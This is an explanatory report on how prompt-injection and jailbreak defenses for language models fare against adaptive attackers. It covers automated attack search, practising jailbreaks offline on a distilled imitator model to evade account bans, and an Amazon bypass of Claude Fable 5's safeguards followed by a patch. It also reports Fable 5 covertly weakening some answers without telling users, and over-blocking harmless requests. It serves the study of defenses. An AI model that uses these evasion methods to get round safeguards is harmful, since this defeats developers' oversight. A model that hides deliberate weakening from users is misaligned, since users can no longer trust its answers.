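This compares a crowd with a single automated run. Up to several hundred people attempted each combination, so the crowd had many more independent chances to find a good idea. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so the researchers expect that several independent runs would improve it considerably. The search also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer model might match the crowd.

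The comparison is still a good reason to include people in tests. A defense that survives one automated attack may fail against a person who tries a different approach, and a developer cannot know in advance which of several hundred people will think of it.

### Eight earlier defenses for agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) had already reported a similar result for eight defenses. Three were detectors, four changed the agent's input, and one fine-tuned the model on attacks. The researchers used 100 test cases and two small open models, and gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense.

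Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense. The benchmark's ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time against one agent and 9% against the other when neither had a defense. Adaptive attacks on the second agent therefore succeeded over five times as often as ordinary ones, even with a defense in place.

Fine-tuning had looked effective at first, cutting the success rate of the ordinary attacks on the first agent from 56% to 12%. However, the training examples included only attacks that the model had already resisted. One of the detectors, also from Protect AI, caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones against the first agent and 10% against the second.

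Most attacks worked best against the defense they were designed for. This suggests that an attacker who does not know which defense is in place would do worse, and that combining defenses might make them harder to beat, though Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations.

### What it costs to break a defense

One objection to these studies is that their attackers had advantages real attackers often lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they gave their reinforcement-learning attacker a description of each defense from its published paper. In some tests, the attacker also saw a detector's confidence scores or the probability the model assigned to a harmful answer. Someone who plants text in a stranger's email may get only one try and never see how the agent responds. The 96% for Meta-SecAlign is the share of tasks on which the search eventually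 succeeded, which may be far higher than the chance that any single attempt works. The study therefore shows that these defenses can be broken, but not how much effort a real attacker would need.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to test whether the defenses work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows a system's design and has ample resources, so that a defense can't do well merely because the test was weak. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, as with good encryption, but they would not call a defense secure if a group of processors could break it in a day. They leave it to later research to determine how efficient such attacks could be.

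In their data, the search took a median of 14 queries to find its first working injection against Llama 3.3 70B before Meta-SecAlign's training and 37 after it, about 2.6 times as many. Each query requires running the agent once and using other models to write and score the injection, but 37 queries would be a small obstacle for someone who can practice on a copy of the system. The attack on Meta-SecAlign used only the agent's visible output and another model's assessment of it, so it did not need hidden scores.

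Yin, Geng and colleagues (*PISmith*, 2026) later trained an attacker that sees only the defended model's output. They found that leading defenses against prompt injection were still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

The objection is stronger when an attacker cannot practice. The best evidence about this comes from the competition, where the researchers recorded the share of all submissions that succeeded. On one task, MELON cut that share from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. If submissions were independent, an attacker would need about 6 for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it. The automated search beat MELON on most tasks, but MELON would have stopped nearly all the individual attempts people made in this case.

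Other defenses gave no such protection. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it for five of the six models tested. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each version and how often. Success rates were lower with MELON for five of six models, but that result could be distorted in the same way.

Repeated attempts also make attacks more likely to succeed against models with built-in defenses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

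Nasr and colleagues therefore show that a near-zero success rate against static attacks is very weak evidence of security against a determined attacker. Breaking several of these defenses takes only tens of queries, so the objection that the attacks need large budgets doesn't hold in those cases for attackers who can practice first. The results don't show that the defenses are useless against people who copy known attacks or get only a few tries, and the researchers say that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

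### Newer defenses that did better

Some defenses published since then have held up much better in adaptive tests. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained a model to resist prompt injection, then attacked it with Nasr and colleagues' search. With up to 800 attempts per task, the search succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% for the same model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. The highest success rate in tests with three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The SecPO model did about as well as before retraining on nine tests of ordinary ability.

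SecPO makes two changes to Meta-SecAlign. First, it searches for strong attacks during training. Another language model keeps revising each injection, and training uses the best of 240 attempts. This approach had worked for images, but earlier researchers had found it too slow for prompt injection.

The second change concerns the loss. Meta-SecAlign minimizes

−log σ(β(m − m₀))

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The margin m is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the attacker's answer, for the model in training. The margin m₀ is the same quantity for the original model. Once m is well above m₀, the loss is close to zero and training has little further effect.

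Suppose β is 1 and the original model favors the attacker's answer, with m₀ at −5. Once training has raised m to 0, which is 5 above m₀, the push from training has fallen to less than 1% of its maximum, even though the model is still as likely to give the attacker's answer as the correct one. SecPO instead calculates m₀ from the prompt without the injection, where the original model strongly favors the correct answer. If that m₀ is 10, the partly trained model is still 10 below it, and training continues at almost full strength.

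The evidence for SecPO has some limits. The team includes developers of Meta-SecAlign, as well as Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for the 12-defense study. Their experience should make the test more competent, but the test was not independent. The attacks used in training were also a form of language-model search, so the 800-attempt test may have been similar to them. The main tests assume that the attacker has no access to the model's weights.

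*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) kept the simple training injections but gave the model more detailed feedback. The original model sees the prompt without the injection and scores each word fragment of the trained model's answer, as in consistency training on a model's own answers. Yin and colleagues' attacker, retrained against each defended model and given ten attempts per example, succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Static attacks on the same benchmark had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 28.9% of the time. SecOPD's result also complicates the argument that training has to search for new attacks, since its stored injections were enough once the feedback improved.

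When training searches for attacks, variety seems to help. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) rewarded the attacking model for finding different kinds of attack. Models trained on the more varied examples were better at resisting a kind of attack the researchers had left out of training.

Other defenses limit what an agent can do even if the model follows an injected instruction. *RATION* (2026) controls an agent's access to its tools according to risk. The attackers knew how it worked, saw the result of each attempt and could run the agent up to 200 times per task, but their two automated attacks succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every action against fixed rules. It cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically for it succeeded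 2.6% of the time. They tested only one such attack and used a small model, so this is weak evidence that Progent would resist a stronger attacker.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of keeping a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that depended on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary software that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Developers can give such a filter an exact list of secrets to look for, but they can't list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon.

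The study of 12 defenses left out those in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed on most of the chosen tasks. Such an agent cannot do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, such as following directions in a document.

These newer results all concern prompt injection, where the developer can tell the system which text to distrust. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the model has to follow the user's instructions to be useful. Consistency training has done well against adaptive jailbreak attackers on small open models, but those attackers started from the same kinds of disguise the models had trained on.

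## Claude Fable 5 and the patch of June 2026

Outsiders seldom learn which jailbreak led a company to patch a commercial model, or what drawbacks the patch had for users. Claude Fable 5 is a partial exception. In June 2026, a US government order prompted by a jailbreak took the model out of service. Anthropic then published an account of the jailbreak and the classifier it had trained to block that jailbreak.

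### The release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems, while anyone could use Fable 5. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for three things: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers.

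When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It makes false positives less disruptive because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. That answer should also carry less risk than one from Fable 5. In documentation quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic rates Opus 4.8 "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" on cybersecurity. Mythos Preview is an earlier model of the same class as Fable 5.

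Before the release, testers in a bug bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner tried static attacks, sending single-message requests for help with cyberattacks both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 helped with none of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute did make progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, according to Anthropic's announcement. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The two accounts can both be right if the jailbreak did not work widely enough to count as universal.

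On June 10 the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have broken Fable 5 and posted what Pliny said was its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Even if the text is genuine, it is not evidence that the classifiers failed, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not count their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

### The bypass and the shutdown

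At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order restricting foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was messaging Fable 5 every minute to see when it would stop, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

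The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one.

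Anthropic then tested weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could have contradicted it.

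The government took the bypass more seriously. According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on that basis would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. On June 26, CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

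The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic doesn't say how long the classifier took to train, so the 19 days without the model are weak evidence of how fast the company can patch. The shutdown kept anyone from using the bypass on Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on the patch, but it also cut off all the model's legitimate users.

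### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure measures the patch's success against the attack it was built to stop. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tried, how much they differed from the original, or how often the technique worked before the patch, so readers can't calculate the improvement from the published figures. It also gives no results for variants or for people who adapt to the new classifier. In the laboratory tests of rapid response, patches lost much of their effect on variants, so the 99% probably overstates how well this patch would work against a reworked bypass.

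If each attempt with the known technique still had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to look for misuse, which makes a long run of failures risky for the attacker. But the attacker also learns from each fallback notice that the last prompt failed.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, at launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible, warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Hidden limits give attackers less to learn from, but they also prevent honest users from knowing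 whether a bad answer was deliberately weakened.

The 99% figure doesn't measure how much harm the patch prevents either. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same result.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agree that both are extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures from the tests. Fable 5 also held up in FAR.AI's comparison of four models, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), though FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, not variants of this one.

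### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is an awkward subject for a classifier because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Shortly after the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to do with four groups of requests:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
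| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a system by breaking into it, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow |

The boundary between the two middle groups is hard to apply. A request to check code for flaws looks the same whether the code contains an obvious mistake or one that only Fable 5 could find. To sort the request correctly, the classifier would first have to identify the flaw and determine whether rival models could find it too.

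Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An example with invented numbers shows how a margin works. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and the requests that Anthropic most wants to stop score 80 or more. If the classifier blocks everything from 80 upwards, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 5 points lets through a dangerous request that would have scored 82. With the threshold lowered to 50, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would have scored between 50 and 55, which are probably harmless. An attacker would have to lower a dangerous request's score by more than 30 points to get it through. But the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 50 and 80.

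Anthropic uses the margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific dangerous behavior out of the model and little else, so its severity is usually low or moderate. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of dangerous behaviors, so the attacker can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

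By June 30, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor. The demonstration exploit in Amazon's report doesn't quite fit that label, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development as high-risk. But it would also be strange to call the exploit dangerous when Haiku 4.5 can produce it.

Unlike a pattern-specific patch, a margin can work against an attack nobody has seen before, but only if the attack makes a modest difference to how dangerous the request looks. A disguise that made a request for malware look like routine debugging could cross a margin of any width. Anthropic therefore also relies on the model's refusal training and on reviewing past conversations.

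The June patch, a new classifier, mainly restored blocks on requests that the bypass had let through and that Anthropic considered unlikely to be dangerous. The bypass amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in code, which is close to what programmers do all day. Anthropic concedes that the classifier now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Its own list says the classifiers should allow such work.

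### Measurements of false positives

Before the shutdown, several outside groups measured how often Fable 5 refused or fell back, so their results describe the original classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects three of these measurements, and another comes from a small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's figure from the launch.

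| Measured by | What the figure counts | Blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions with at least one fallback | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general test of useful work | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| Anonymous test | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

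The figures differ mainly because the groups asked about different things. Most people rarely ask about biology or hacking, while tests of advanced models include many science questions. Anthropic also would not consider all of these blocks mistakes, since it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

The anonymous test comes closest to measuring clear errors by the classifiers. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked about half of the medicine and chemistry questions, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

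The classifiers also blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security. With so few questions, the true block rate could be as high as 18%. This kind of test would probably miss the side effects of the June patch anyway, since they fall on people working with code. None of these tests measured how often the classifiers interrupted ordinary programming before and after the patch.

The effect of a false positive depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 normally answers instead. Through the API, which other companies' software uses, the request is refused unless the customer has turned on this fallback. Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It got 93.18% with fallback answers included and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, so it must have refused at least 37% of the questions. Most users would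 hardly notice the loss with the fallback on, but without it the model would be of little use for science.

Agents' Last Exam found that Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a long task and recorded the change only in a separate log. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate on tasks with a switch was 17.6%. The two sets of tasks were different, so switching may not explain the whole gap.

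The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released the model without strict safeguards, so users who were sent back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have had to use Opus all the time. That is a good argument for the safeguards as a package, and it may also justify the June patch if the government would otherwise have kept the model offline. It doesn't help a developer decide whether the next patch is worth its false positives once the model is in service.

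### The August rewrite

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. For the replacement, it rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It also asked internal and external experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples based on the rules.

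People should now get answers from Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. If the mix of requests in Anthropic's tests resembled ordinary use, about 85% of earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

A developer can achieve that by teaching the classifier to tell harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, or by blocking less and letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic describes the change as the first kind, and says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. It does not report how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed, so readers cannot check how much of the improvement came from accuracy. It also gives no success rate for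 jailbreaks against the new classifier.

### How many harmful requests get through

Anthropic's account of the June patch has the same gap. The 99% figure implies a miss rate under 1% for one technique, but the company published no miss rate for harmful cybersecurity requests in general, with or without a jailbreak.

The nearest substitute is the independent attack study *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. On cybersecurity requests, the subject Anthropic was most worried about, the study's two main automated attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.24% against Opus 4.8. The study did not compare Fable 5 before and after the patch, try Amazon's technique, or separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's own training.

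The study showed how much refusing can improve a model's score. Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the attack prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Adaptive search got harmful answers to 5.0% of all requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% of those to Opus 4.8. When the study counted only the prompts that each model answered, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%, so nearly all of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from declining to reply. However, Fable 5 resisted one-shot persuasion much better than Opus 4.8, even among the prompts it answered.

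Blocking still protects against attacks, since an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply. But when robustness depends on blocking, a developer who reduces false positives may also lose some robustness. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, has fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its cybersecurity safety margin is wide because the model is more capable. In the attack study, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of the prompts, and the attack success rate on cybersecurity requests was 1.17%, about four times Fable 5's but still low. The researchers used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could account for part of that rise.

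Tests that report both errors together make this trade-off easier to see. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including under common jailbreaks.

### Deciding which jailbreaks deserve a patch

A patch keeps producing false positives as long as it stays in place. Whether it is worth having despite them depends on what the jailbreak would have let attackers do.

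The Fable 5 dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since drafted a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic describes four criteria.

*Capability gain* is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, including other models. A technique that speeds up experts' work scores high, while one that produces many wrong answers scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

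*Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

*Ease of weaponization* is how little work someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique, so a published jailbreak gets the full score and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret can get zero.

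Roughly, the first two criteria describe how much harm each attacker could do, and the other two describe how many attackers could do it and how soon. Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as only informational. Without that rule, a well-known and easy trick could get a high total even though it produced nothing an attacker couldn't find elsewhere.

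Anthropic can raise the level afterwards but not lower it. It might raise it if a single output is dangerous by itself, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is more serious when combined with others. For the worst cases, it promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

A jailbreak's severity on this scale depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

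By this measure, Amazon's bypass should also score zero for capability gain if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked. It would then rank at the bottom of the scale, and a developer following the scale would have little reason to accept more false positives to block it. Anthropic patched it anyway, while the model was offline and the government was waiting. Anthropic also helped write the scale after this dispute, and a rule that rates the dispute's central jailbreak as harmless is convenient for the company. The rule is still reasonable, provided that someone other than the developer can check the comparison with weaker models.

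CNAS would give that job to the government. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from different companies and rate it on four criteria of their own:

| What the criterion asks | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| For how many requests does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
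| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | partly under diffusion |
| Does it last through long conversations and agent tasks? | no separate criterion | Depth |

A cyberattack can take an agent many steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one reply is much less useful there than for a single question about chemistry.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. The system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria are close to the first three of Anthropic's. Ferreira compares the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to repair first.

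A jailbreak can be rated only if someone reports it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in the model. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

Rating a jailbreak only by what its finder did with it can also understate its danger, since government testers' automated system once turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. A technique that reveals only easy flaws today might therefore deserve a patch because a more persistent attacker could strengthen it. CNAS's proposal addresses this by having the government test variants of each reported jailbreak as well as the original.

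## Attacks and attackers that move to other models

A patch changes one developer's system, but attackers can use many others. They can develop an attack on another model and then use it on the patched one, or get the harmful help directly from the other model.

### Jailbreaks that work on several models

An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and works unchanged on another. Transfer drew wide attention in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the gradients of small open models to find strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests. They then added the same strings to requests they sent to commercial models, whose weights they could not see. By trying several strings, they succeeded on more than four-fifths of the requests to GPT-3.5 and about half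 of those to GPT-4, but only about 2% of those to Claude 2. One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which might explain why the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models.

Those rates are out of date. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests a year later, strings developed on another model worked on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Transfer varies so much between models that researchers have had trouble predicting it.

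In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests. They ran each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counts as a success if its highest score is at least 0.5.

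They also measured how similarly two models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that produced the closest activations in a model, and treated these as the prompt's neighbors. The similarity of two models is then

neighbor pairs found in both models / neighbor pairs found in at least one

If the models agree on an average of 44 neighbors out of 100, for example, their similarity is 44/156, or 0.28.

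A prompt's strength on one model helped to predict whether it would succeed on another. The prediction was always good for very similar models, while for dissimilar ones it was sometimes good and sometimes poor. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. (This measures how well strength predicts success, which is different from the share of jailbreaks that carry over.)

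Similar models often share a developer and training data, so the correlation alone does not show that similar representations cause transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made three pairs of models from different families more alike by training one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a process called distillation. They also included the trained model's own refusals in the training data so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 neighbors in 100 to about 59.

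After a model was distilled from the target to imitate it, prompts that were strong on the imitator worked better on the target. This was true of both existing jailbreaks and strings optimized on the imitator. An attacker could prepare this way without sending the target any harmful requests, so a developer who looks only for those would not notice the preparation.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not just gaps in their safety training. The distillation experiment supports this, but Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization could also be part of the explanation. Models that represent text in similar ways and learn to refuse from similar examples would probably have similar gaps in their safety training. Under either explanation, patching one model leaves the same weakness in others, where attackers can study it.

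### Practice on a model that nobody watches

Several of the defenses described earlier depend on attackers failing where the developer can see them. Bans limit the number of attempts, and rapid response requires the developer to observe a jailbreak first. Both defenses are weaker when attacks or attackers can move between models.

Suppose an attacker has to test 2,000 prompts to find a strong jailbreak, and the provider bans an account after five failures. Testing the prompts on the provider's model would use up about 400 accounts and give the provider plenty of warning. Testing them on a downloaded model takes only computing time. If one in ten strong jailbreaks found this way also works on the provider's model, the attacker needs to try about seven there, using two accounts, for an even chance that one works. The provider may see nothing until the attack is nearly finished.

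A patch to a separate classifier is less vulnerable to this kind of preparation, because the model an attacker downloads does not include the provider's classifier. The classifier can still block a prompt that would fool the target model before the prompt reaches it. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because, they argue, an attacker can use distillation to prepare against safeguards in a model's weights, however much the developer strengthens them.

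Their experiments did not include a commercial model or a classifier, so they provide no evidence about how often jailbreaks carry over to a system with both.

### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

An attacker who can get the same help from a model with weaker defenses doesn't need an attack that transfers between models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models to measure how much their defenses differ in strength.

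They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public papers, code and forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for instance by presenting it as a document for the model to complete. The rest strengthen or disguise the request, or follow up on the model's first answer. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

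Timm and colleagues tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. If a combination worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. An answer counted only if automated checks found that it complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained at least half of a list of harmful details.

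| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That implies total spending of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

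Most attackers need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would take to find the first. They assumed that an attacker tries each combination on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. They also treated jailbreaks that share most of their components as partly the same discovery.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
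|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

By this estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost more than $300 to break in every domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that both models broke for under $300, but that is true only of the simpler average. The order of the models was the same under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

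For the two models that resisted every combination tested, the researchers estimate that an attacker using this method would need to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists among the combinations. The estimate uses a standard statistical rule. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true share that work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that share, 1,000 random attempts would all fail about 5% of the time.

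The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are too low for someone who would have to build it. They are probably too high for an expert. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an attacker with the same experience could expect the first or second combination to work.

### What the four-model comparison leaves open

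All four models faced the same 1,500 combinations, so the results also give some evidence about transfer. None of the 448 jailbreaks that were universal on Grok 4.5 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither were any of the 249 that were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some may have worked on a few individual requests, but an attacker with a reliable jailbreak for one of the weaker models would have gained little by trying it on the stronger ones. For the best-defended models, static jailbreaks reused unchanged now seem a smaller problem than the help attackers can get from other models.

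The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be more effective. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, either. A model can therefore pass a test like FAR.AI's and still be vulnerable to a skilled team with a working day, although getting one set of hacking tips is easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

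Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct or would help someone carry out an attack. They did check their automated scoring against human judgments of 600 answers. The scoring counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher.

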